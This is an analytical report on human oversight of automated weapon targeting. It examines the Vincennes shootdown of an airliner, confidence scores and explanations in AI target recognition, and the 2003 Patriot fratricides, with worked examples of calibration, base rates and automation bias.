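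The timing counts against Rogers's explanation. The system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, so the track was gone by about 10:23:45. Crowe dates the false altitude reports that reached Rogers to just after that. Most of them came from the tactical information coordinator, who remembered the number changing to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. The A-6 may explain why others remembered a descent at 20 to 25 miles, and hearing about a descent could have led the crew to expect one, but it explains the last reports less well. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper, presents the swapped numbers as one possible explanation.

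### An altitude without a trend

The console readout showed the aircraft's current altitude, so an operator had to read the number, remember it and look again to find out whether the aircraft was climbing. Between 12 and 10 miles from the ship, the recorded altitude rose by 580 feet in roughly 19 seconds. An operator who watched for five seconds would have seen a five-digit number change by about 150.

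During this time the coordinator was calling out reports whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Crist writes that he reported the aircraft falling 1,000 feet per mile. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might simply have called out the range alone, which others took for altitude, or misread his display and swapped the two values.

The recorded numbers fit a mix-up between range and altitude well. At 12 miles the airliner was at 12,370 feet, so its range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were almost the same number. As it came closer, its range fell while its altitude rose. A listener who took "eleven, ten, nine" to mean thousands of feet would conclude that the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator remembered it at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, although it was almost 3,000 feet higher. This explanation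 is an inference from a few figures, one of them from memory, but it accounts for the reported rate of descent, which neither stress nor the A-6 does by itself.

After someone said the aircraft's altitude was "decreasing", crew members passed the report on without checking it. Three others supported it, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. Rogers's adviser on air defence relayed it without consulting his own readout. He later said the data had meant nothing to him because "I reacted to people". This is almost the reverse of automation bias, since he trusted colleagues he knew over a machine that was right.

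Rogers was even less likely to catch the error. His screen and console were set to the gunboats, and he habitually left the altitude readout to operators who, he said, were better trained to use it.

### The display or the crew

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, published when parts of Fogarty's report leaked, summed up the official conclusion in its title. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were sound. He attributed the false reports largely to stress, task fixation and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday, and the ship was already in a gunfight.

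The tapes rule out a radar fault and show how unreliable the crew's memories were. Several people remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, but according to Fogarty, it fell to that altitude 33 seconds after impact. Operators also remembered a Mode III code of 6675, which the system never recorded for the airliner.

These memories entered the official account before anyone had analysed the tapes. The ship's report that day said the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots (about 512 miles per hour). Crowe at first told the public that it had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those claims with Fogarty's findings. Accounts that describe a descending airliner repeat the crew's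 belief, but the recorded data show no descent before the missiles struck.

Fogarty found that the equipment worked as designed, but it could still be poorly designed. The display of the air corridor is another example of poor design. The corridor was 20 miles wide, and the airliner was about 3.4 miles from its centre, but the screen in front of Rogers's adviser showed the corridor as a single line, drawn slightly out of place. Rogers counted the aircraft's distance from the centreline as a sign of hostility, which was easy to do when the screen did not show the corridor's width.

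The crew of the Sides tracked the same aircraft, read a similar civilian code and took it for an airliner carrying pilgrims. Their captain judged that it was no threat. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, so the comparison does not show that the people aboard the Vincennes were to blame. It also cannot separate the effect of the display from the effect of the situation.

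Stress and expectation help to explain why someone reported a descent and why others believed it, while the displays help to explain why the error lasted for the 20 to 30 seconds between the first such report and the decision to fire. The correct altitude was available throughout, but checking it took attention that the crew were giving to the gunboats and to one another.

It is less certain whether Rogers would have spared the airliner if he had known its correct altitude. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the matter, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that distance, this one had not answered any warning, and Rogers had almost no time left. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the computer's information. The tapes cannot show what Rogers would have done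 with information he never took in.

### The recommended changes

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider an option to show altitude on the large screens, and investigate making the identification gate follow the selected track automatically. He also asked for a review of how it trained operators to use the identification equipment. Crowe, who had watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the system, wanted the US Department of Defense to look at marking a track as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. He also wanted designers to separate vital information from the rest, so that commanders would not have to shift their attention between displays.

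Crowe's trend marker addresses the altitude error more directly than Fogarty's number, because the operator would not have to compare successive altitudes. The system already held the altitude history the marker would need. The marker would still have to appear where Rogers was looking, and his own screen was set to the surface battle.

A trend marker, too, helps only if the operator has selected the right track. If an operator had typed 4474 and seen "descending" beside it, the display would have reinforced the mistake. None of these recommendations dealt with the track number changing without notice. A display could keep the old number beside the new one for a few minutes, or warn anyone who typed 4474 that it now belonged to another aircraft. It could also show the selected track's position on the map, where an A-6 more than 100 miles away would be hard to confuse with an airliner 20 miles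 away.

### What the tapes preserved

Couriers took the ship's data tapes to a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, where analysts recovered nearly everything on them. The tapes recorded the position, speed, altitude and identification codes of every track second by second, along with the data link messages, the button presses at many consoles and the information available on those consoles' readouts. Without the tapes, investigators would have relied mainly on witnesses, several of whom sincerely remembered the aircraft descending.

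Analysts could not extract data from the part of Aegis that ran the command displays. This was the most important gap, because it meant they could not determine what the people closest to the decision (Rogers, his air-defence adviser and the tactical action officer) had done at their consoles. The tapes showed that the correct altitude was available to the adviser, but not whether he had selected the airliner when the false reports came in. Crist nevertheless issued the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the information he passed on, but the Secretary of Defense later ordered the letter withdrawn.

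The Vincennes record suggests what a weapon's log would need for a similar reconstruction.

| What the log must hold | Why it mattered on the Vincennes |
|---|---|
| Time, on one clock for all entries | Analysts could time console actions to the second but had to estimate when some other events happened |
| Sensor input | The ship's radar and the airliner's own altitude signal both showed a steady climb |
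| The machine's classification, with its evidence and any change of track number | Analysts could follow the airliner from 4474 to 4131 and confirm that the computer never held a Mode II code for it |
| What each screen displayed | This was missing for the three most important positions |
| Operator actions, including spoken reports | The tapes preserved the five-second look at track 4474, but investigators relied on witnesses for what the crew said to one another |

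On the Vincennes, a person decided that the track was an F-14. In an autonomous weapon, software would make that classification, so the log would also have to preserve the target profile and the software version in use. Without them, investigators could establish that the weapon had classified an airliner as a fighter, but could not rerun the data through the same software to find out why.

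## Identification: confidence scores and explanations from AI target recognition

Software that identifies objects in images can show where an identification came from and how certain it is, which the "F-14" label on the Vincennes did not. Most of this software uses neural networks, programs that learn to sort images into categories from many labelled examples. To catch a wrong identification, an operator has to judge how much to trust the network's output.

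The simplest display shows only the AI's classification. In the simulated drone task of *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), the aiming mark turns red for a target and blue for a non-target. Designers can add a confidence score, ranked alternatives, a warning that the input is unlike the training data, a map of the image regions that influenced the classification, and a comparison with a second sensor.

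### What a display can add to the verdict

Suppose the patrol aircraft from the planning example photographs a vehicle, and its network sorts vehicles into three categories. The network computes a raw score for each category, say 4 for military truck, 2 for civilian lorry and 1 for bus. A standard formula called softmax converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of all three.

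Military truck: e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 ÷ 64.7 ≈ 84%

The lorry gets about 11% and the bus 4%. The largest share is the confidence score, and the full list gives the ranked alternatives.

The shares depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of −6, −8 and −9 would also give the truck 84%, even though they indicate a much weaker match with all three categories. The system also cannot give a share to anything outside its list, so it has to classify a combine harvester as a truck, a lorry or a bus, possibly with high confidence. Showing ranked alternatives helps when the second entry is "civilian lorry", because the operator then knows which mistake to look for, but the alternatives will not include the harvester.

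A warning about unfamiliar input is meant to alert the operator to objects unlike those in the training images, such as a harvester. Before it chooses a category, a network reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features. Software can measure how far a new image's features are from those of the training images and show a warning beyond a set distance. Alternatively, developers can train several networks separately and have the software show a warning when their answers differ. Neither method would help with a market trader's lorry of the same model as an army truck, because the image is familiar and only the vehicle's use is different. Snow or a replacement camera might also trigger warnings about vehicles that the network identifies correctly.

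Software can map the regions that influenced an identification by covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring how far the confidence score falls, or by calculating how strongly each pixel affects the score. It then colours the influential areas. Colour on the road beside the vehicle gives the operator good reason to doubt the identification. The operator learns little if the colour is on the cargo bed, since either kind of truck could have one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that different explanation methods often give conflicting results for the same model and the same case.

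If a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, makes a separate identification, the display can show both results or a single combined one. Combining them usually improves accuracy but hides any disagreement between the sensors. Mishra and colleagues note that networks trained on several kinds of input often rely on whichever is easiest to learn. A combined result may therefore depend almost entirely on one sensor.

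Combined scores can also be wrong for simpler reasons. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a drone-detection system whose developers ran three detectors on background noise. All three reported no drone, yet the combined threat score was 0.68 because the software had counted confidence in "no drone" as evidence of a drone. The developers corrected the fault, but an operator looking only at the combined score could not have noticed it.

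Showing all of this at once would crowd the screen, so designers can show some of it only when the operator asks. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a simulated search for ground troops in which participants saw a classification and could "review" it to get three pieces of satellite data and a statement of the system's confidence. But operators may review only the classifications that already look doubtful to them, and so miss wrong ones that look plausible.

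### What a confidence score is worth

A recognizer is well calibrated if about 80% of the identifications it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each confidence band:

Expected calibration error = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

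n is the number of cases in a band, N is the total number of cases, and the sum is over all bands. This table shows a worked example for an invented test of 1,000 images.

| Images in the band | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 93% | 2 points | 1.0 |
| 300 | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 1.8 |
| 200 | 60% | 46% | 14 points | 2.8 |

The weighted gaps add up to an expected calibration error of 5.6 percentage points. Perfect calibration would give zero.

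An average like this can hide frequent errors on one type of object. The 500 images in the top band might consist of 400 tanks, all correctly identified, and 100 trucks, of which only 65 were correctly identified. The band would still be 93% correct, but about a third of the truck identifications marked 95% would be wrong. A recognizer can also have a low calibration error without being useful. If 1% of the objects on a road were valid targets, software that gave every object a 1% chance of being one would have a calibration error of zero but could not distinguish the targets from the other objects.

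Confidence scores calibrated in tests can also become unreliable in a new environment. Developers can adjust the scores to match the recognizer's accuracy on a particular set of images. If dust, low sun or a different camera then makes the recognizer less accurate, the scores may not fall to match, because the softmax formula does not measure how far conditions have changed.

Test images may also be easier to classify than those the system encounters in use. The medical study *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) used 549 images of white blood cells, and kept only those on which three experts agreed about the cell type. This makes the answer key reliable, but if developers chose military test images in the same way, they would leave out half-hidden vehicles on which analysts disagree, and the measured calibration would not cover those cases.

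Even if every image were as clear as the test images, the scores could still be wrong because the mix of objects had changed.

### Ten valid targets among a thousand objects

Suppose a weapon's sensors scan 1,000 objects, of which 10 are valid targets. The recognizer flags 95% of the valid targets and 5% of everything else.

Valid targets flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Other objects flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

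Share of flags that are right: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

The recognizer raises about 59 flags, and roughly five out of six are wrong because only a small share of the objects are valid targets (a low base rate). Even a 5% error rate across the many other objects produces far more false flags than true ones.

Suppose the developers had tested the same recognizer on 500 valid targets and 500 other objects. It would have flagged 475 of the targets and 25 of the other objects, so 95% of its flags would have been right. A "95%" printed beside each flag would be accurate in the test but badly wrong on the road, even though the recognizer's error rates were the same in both.

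Cutting the rate of false flags from 5% to 1% would raise the share of flags that are right from 16% to about half. Keeping the first sensor as it is and adding a second with the same error rates could do better. If the two sensors' mistakes were independent, about 78% of the flags that both raised would be right. If they made their mistakes on the same objects, the figure would stay at 16%, and the operator would see both sensors flag the same false targets.

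### People checking identifications

The operator could also check those 59 flags. Automation bias would weaken that check, and several experiments have measured how people treat advice about what an object is.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" or to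 be still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised this rate by only about two percentage points. Participants' knowledge and experience of AI had a larger effect. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias.

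That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and it is sensible for anyone who is unsure. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The experiment also did not test the kind of confidence scores a network produces, because the description applied to the adviser in general and not to each image.

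In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

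The cadets' training may explain this, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. Cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. Unlike the public, cadets were clearly more willing to switch when the adviser was described as well tested.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. However, they counted 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). If they included all those rounds, they counted cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer as rejecting correct advice.

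*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 36 trained, active-duty US Navy personnel searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats. Software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, with no score or reason, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. When rested, they found 79.4% of the main targets with the circles and 78.7% without them, so the circles gave no measurable benefit. Across the sessions, they accepted between 21% and 27% of the false circles and rejected between 17% and 22% of the correct ones.

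These rates come from sonar images and may not hold for road vehicles, but they give a sense of scale. If operators accepted a quarter of the false flags and four-fifths of the true ones in the example of 1,000 objects, they would approve about 12 invalid targets and 8 valid ones. Checking would remove most of the false flags, but most of the objects the operators approved would still be invalid targets.

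The Navy participants also stayed awake for about 24 hours and repeated the task. They still found about 79% of the targets, but their confidence ratings became worse at separating correct detections from false alarms. Their score fell from 0.75 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In real missions, commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. The experiment can't show whether the circles helped tired operators, because nobody did the task without them late at night.

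### How operators respond to scores

A score for each object could help operators decide which identifications to check, but the evidence that it does so is weak. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing the automation's confidence did not make people's use of its advice more accurate. Participants did respond to the stated confidence, correctly rejecting advice 74% of the time when it was lower but only 64% of the time when it was higher. Rejecting high-confidence advice less often is reasonable if high-confidence errors are rare. But if a recognizer is overconfident in a new environment, operators are least likely to catch the errors to which it gives high scores.

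Low scores can make people more careful. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast-cancer diagnosis, found that low displayed confidence reduced participants' trust in the AI and their agreement with it. It also cites research in which pilots with live confidence updates were less likely to follow recommendations blindly. But participants in the cancer study took longer over their diagnoses when confidence was low. An operator with a short time budget may be unable to spend longer on the objects that are hardest to identify.

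Operators also judge a machine by the errors they notice. Smith and colleagues cite work by Madhavan and others in which people relied less on an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on the difficult ones. A recognizer that mistakes an obvious bus for a truck might likewise lose an operator's trust, even for hidden vehicles that it identifies better than a person can.

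### When two sources agree

Mishra and colleagues tested the comparison between sources in a civilian task, in which 240 people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. An AI gave advice based on photographs and technical data, and half the participants also saw a separate assessment from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time both when the two assessments agreed and when they conflicted, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct.

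| Assessments | Measure | Combined advice only | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Accepted correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agree | Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Conflict | Accepted correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Conflict | Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing agreement made people accept the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing conflict made almost no difference, although it should have prompted them to look more carefully. The figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars in each group, so their exact size is uncertain.

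On a real weapon, agreement between sensors may well be informative, but how much weight operators should give it depends on whether the sensors make independent mistakes. Both assessments in the experiment came from the same AI model, so they could easily share a mistake. A camera and a thermal sensor could also share mistakes if developers trained both recognizers on examples with the same labelling errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability. This would avoid the false reassurance, though they have not yet tested it.

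### The dispute over explanations

Supporters of explanation displays argue that operators cannot judge an identification sensibly if they see only the result. The route-planning experiments described earlier support this view, since reasons and stated uncertainty helped people reject flawed plans. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* provides further support. Among participants who also saw confidence information, greater transparency raised correct acceptances from 87% to 91% and left correct rejections almost unchanged, at 72% and 73%. These participants took an average of 10.7 seconds to decide with high transparency and 11.4 with low, and rated their workload slightly lower with high transparency.

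Critics reply that explanations make people more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. In the car experiment, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy rose, but mainly because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Participants given both explanations and separate assessments made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the AI's advice.

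Other studies found a similar gap between trust and performance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants an AI's prediction and then an explanation. After the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), medical users gave average trust ratings of 8.8 to an AI with explanations, 7.3 to one without, and 8.4 to their own manual work. The study treats this as a strong sign of misplaced trust, but the ratings alone cannot establish that, because the trust would be justified if the AI outperformed its users. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI predictions improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

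The evidence for unearned trust is stronger than the evidence for extra load. Explanations slowed people down in only some of the route-planning work, and in the cancer study, diagnoses took longer after low confidence scores. Most of the findings on trust come from medicine and everyday judgements, where people had time to think. An operator under pressure would have less opportunity to test an explanation, so unearned trust could well be a worse problem in a weapon's control room.

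Both sides may be right about different kinds of explanation. Mishra and colleagues point out that their displays described how the AI had reached its advice but gave participants no new evidence about the car. They cite work by Fok and Weld suggesting that explanations help most when people can use them to verify the answer. An operator can check "three axles, canvas cover" against the picture and would see at once if the vehicle were a bus, but a coloured patch over the vehicle gives the operator nothing comparable to check.

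A civilian lorry might also have three axles and a canvas cover, so the most useful explanation would give the operator a reason to choose "military truck" over the next category on the list. The display would have to point to a feature that a military truck has and a civilian lorry lacks. If the software cannot find one in the image, the operator needs to know that before accepting the identification. Mishra and colleagues draw on the same idea of explaining by comparison, from work by Tim Miller, when they suggest explaining why two assessments conflict instead of justifying each one separately.

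## The decision to fire: Patriot air defence in Iraq, 2003

In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system's software had misidentified the aircraft, and its crews failed to catch the error. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the track was accurate but people mislabelled it.

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where the crew work at screens. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and studied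 the shootdowns for the Army.

Patriot works at lower altitudes than Safeguard did, where the sky is more crowded and the software is more likely to misidentify something. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley writes that the Army became complacent after the war and relied on automatic mode from then on.

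### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq was descending through 17,938 feet towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile heading straight for them. The crew sent an identification request and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they took to be self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry.

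The battery's operating mode is uncertain. The summary says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone approved the launch. It lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that the weapon fired by itself. However, Hawley implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode.

The crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Their equipment for the encrypted signal, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not answer.

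The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Procedures existed for flying home without identification, but the aircrew could use them only if they knew about the fault. A self-check on the aircraft that covered every type of failure could therefore have prevented the accident.

The inquiry also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributing factor. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled both modes. The crew's lack of a picture of the airspace probably mattered more. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with broken equipment if they had had that picture.

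US Central Command put more weight on the Tornado's fault. Its investigators blamed the failed equipment for the misidentification and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release. The British explanation is more convincing, because equipment faults are common enough that an air-defence system has to tolerate them. The British inquiry also criticized the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat in Iraq, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. If the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

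### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles.

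The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Near the expected interception point, the Patriot missile switched to its own seeker, which found White's aircraft instead. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had engaged.

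Central Command described the order differently. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC report, quotes Central Command's finding that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which sounds as if the staff meant to fire. If so, the interface gave them false information about the target but not about what their order would do. Neither account gives how many seconds the staff had, though Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask the Air Force for permission.

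If the interference came from radars following the same aircraft, the two batteries were not independent sources, so their agreement was weak evidence that the missile existed. Their reports must still have looked like confirmation.

### Supervision by exception

In supervision by exception, the system proceeds unless the operator vetoes its action. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, the operator has "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits level 5 and its automatic mode level 6.

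The time budget means something different at each of these two levels. As an invented example, suppose an operator has 10 seconds to respond but needs 3 to notice a new track, 12 to query its classification and compare it with another source, 2 to decide and 1 to press a button.

10 − 3 − 12 − 2 − 1 = −8 seconds

If the system needs approval to fire, an operator who runs out of time doesn't fire, and a real missile may get through. Under supervision by exception, where the system fires unless the operator vetoes, the same delay results in a launch, even if the operator was about to find the mistake. To avoid this, the operator has to veto first and check afterwards, which is dangerous if the missile is real.

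With the same invented times, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have had 42 seconds of their minute left to check, but without a data link they had little to check against. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they were not in the habit of using spare time to check.

A countdown to the automatic launch would show the crew how long they have to veto it. A crew deciding whether to approve a launch instead needs to know how long they can wait and still intercept the target. If the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had known that they could safely wait another 20 seconds, they could have watched whether the track kept behaving like a missile. A countdown without that information might just make the crew hurry.

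Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, so their last chance to prevent a mistake comes after launch. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls that judgement hindsight. The abort command gives operators more time to decide, but it is of little use if the screen still shows an enemy missile.

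### Why a reliable machine is hard to doubt

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that automation bias leads operators to stop monitoring properly and to follow the machine's recommendation without thinking. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Boredom is only part of the explanation. Even an alert operator has reason to distrust their own doubts when the software is usually right. Suppose the software misclassifies one track in 1,000, and a skilled operator doubts 90% of its wrong classifications but only 2% of its correct ones. About 96% of the operator's doubts would then be mistaken.

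Wrong classifications doubted: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

Correct classifications doubted: 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20

Share of doubts that are justified: 0.9 ÷ 20.9 ≈ 4%

About 24 of every 25 doubts would be mistaken, and acting on a mistaken doubt could let a real missile through. If engineers cut the software's error rate to one in 10,000, fewer than one doubt in 200 would be justified. Operators therefore have more reason to ignore the warning signs of a rare failure when the software is more reliable, unless the interface provides independent evidence that helps them tell which doubts are justified.

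The crews in Iraq also needed a measure of reliability based on engagements rather than on observations of aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units. It estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could cause a shootdown. There were only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The two shootdowns were a tiny fraction of the possible observations but 18% of the 11 engagements by US units.

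*Machine Failing* gives a rate of three in 12 because it includes an incident in which a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. That incident was not a Patriot launch, so Hawley's two in 11 is the better measure here. Eleven cases are too few to predict a future rate, but the gap between the two rates still shows the effect of a low base rate, as in the earlier example of 1,000 scanned objects.

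Hawley found that a series of operational tests had revealed misclassifications by the Patriot system, but the information had not reached operator training or procedures. Crews still believed that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

A similar gap had contributed to a failure in 1991, when a Patriot battery did not intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing*, a timing error made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but nobody prioritised it because they didn't expect crews to leave the system running for so long. A readout of the hours since the last restart, with an alert at a set limit, would have warned the crew in advance.

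### The missing probes

The table compares five probes with what the crews had. The last column is inferred from the accidents, because nobody tested these displays on the crews involved.

| Probe | What the crews had in 2003 | What a better display could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the classification | A missile symbol on the Tornado crew's screen | That the classification rested on a broad flight profile and a missing reply |
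| Known error rate | No effective warning, although tests had found misclassifications | How often tracks marked for attack had turned out to be aircraft |
| Disagreement between sources | No wider air picture for the Tornado; two matching reports for the F/A-18 | Data from other radars, and a warning when two sources could share a fault |
| Current mode | Launchers on standby, with automatic fire still selected | That "ready" would launch a missile |
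| Time left to veto | About a minute for the Tornado; no published figure for the F/A-18 | Time before automatic launch, and how long the crew could safely wait |

A blank or a "no response" on the display could not explain why a reply was missing. An object may fail to answer an identification query because it is an enemy missile, because its equipment is broken or because the battery has not loaded the right codes. The display could at least distinguish between a query that received no answer and a query the battery was unable to send. It could also remind the crew that a missing reply proves little. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises.

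A list of reasons for the classification would have been less useful in the case of the F/A-18. The software classified the false track as a ballistic missile, so the list would probably have included a convincing trajectory and speed. The crew needed evidence from outside the Patriot radars, or a warning that radars in this arrangement could generate false tracks.

The launcher order is the clearest case for a better mode display. A design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, calls for automated systems to inform users when they manually select a potentially unsafe mode. Small labels reading "automatic" and "ready" might meet that requirement, but the operator would still have to work out what they mean together. A safer interface would show the consequence, for example "Ready: will fire at track 12 immediately", and offer a separate command to prepare the launcher without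 firing. A confirmation step would also help, though it would take some of the seconds available to respond to a real missile.

Mode confusion also occurs in systems other than weapons. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* recounts that the captain had switched the steering system to a backup mode, which let crew at different stations take control and left them confused about who was controlling the propellers. The crew had learned to ignore fault notices because the display was crowded and hard to read.

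### Training or better displays

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An untrained operator may be able to veto an engagement but has no basis for deciding when to do so. After 1991 the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley reports that the training emphasized "rote drills", so crews became quick at standard procedures without learning to recognize cases that the procedures did not fit. An Army board judged the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

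Others put more weight on design. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would probably not have made the accidents much less likely, because they would still have had little time or information with which to overrule the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control over Patriot, with changes to software, displays and training.

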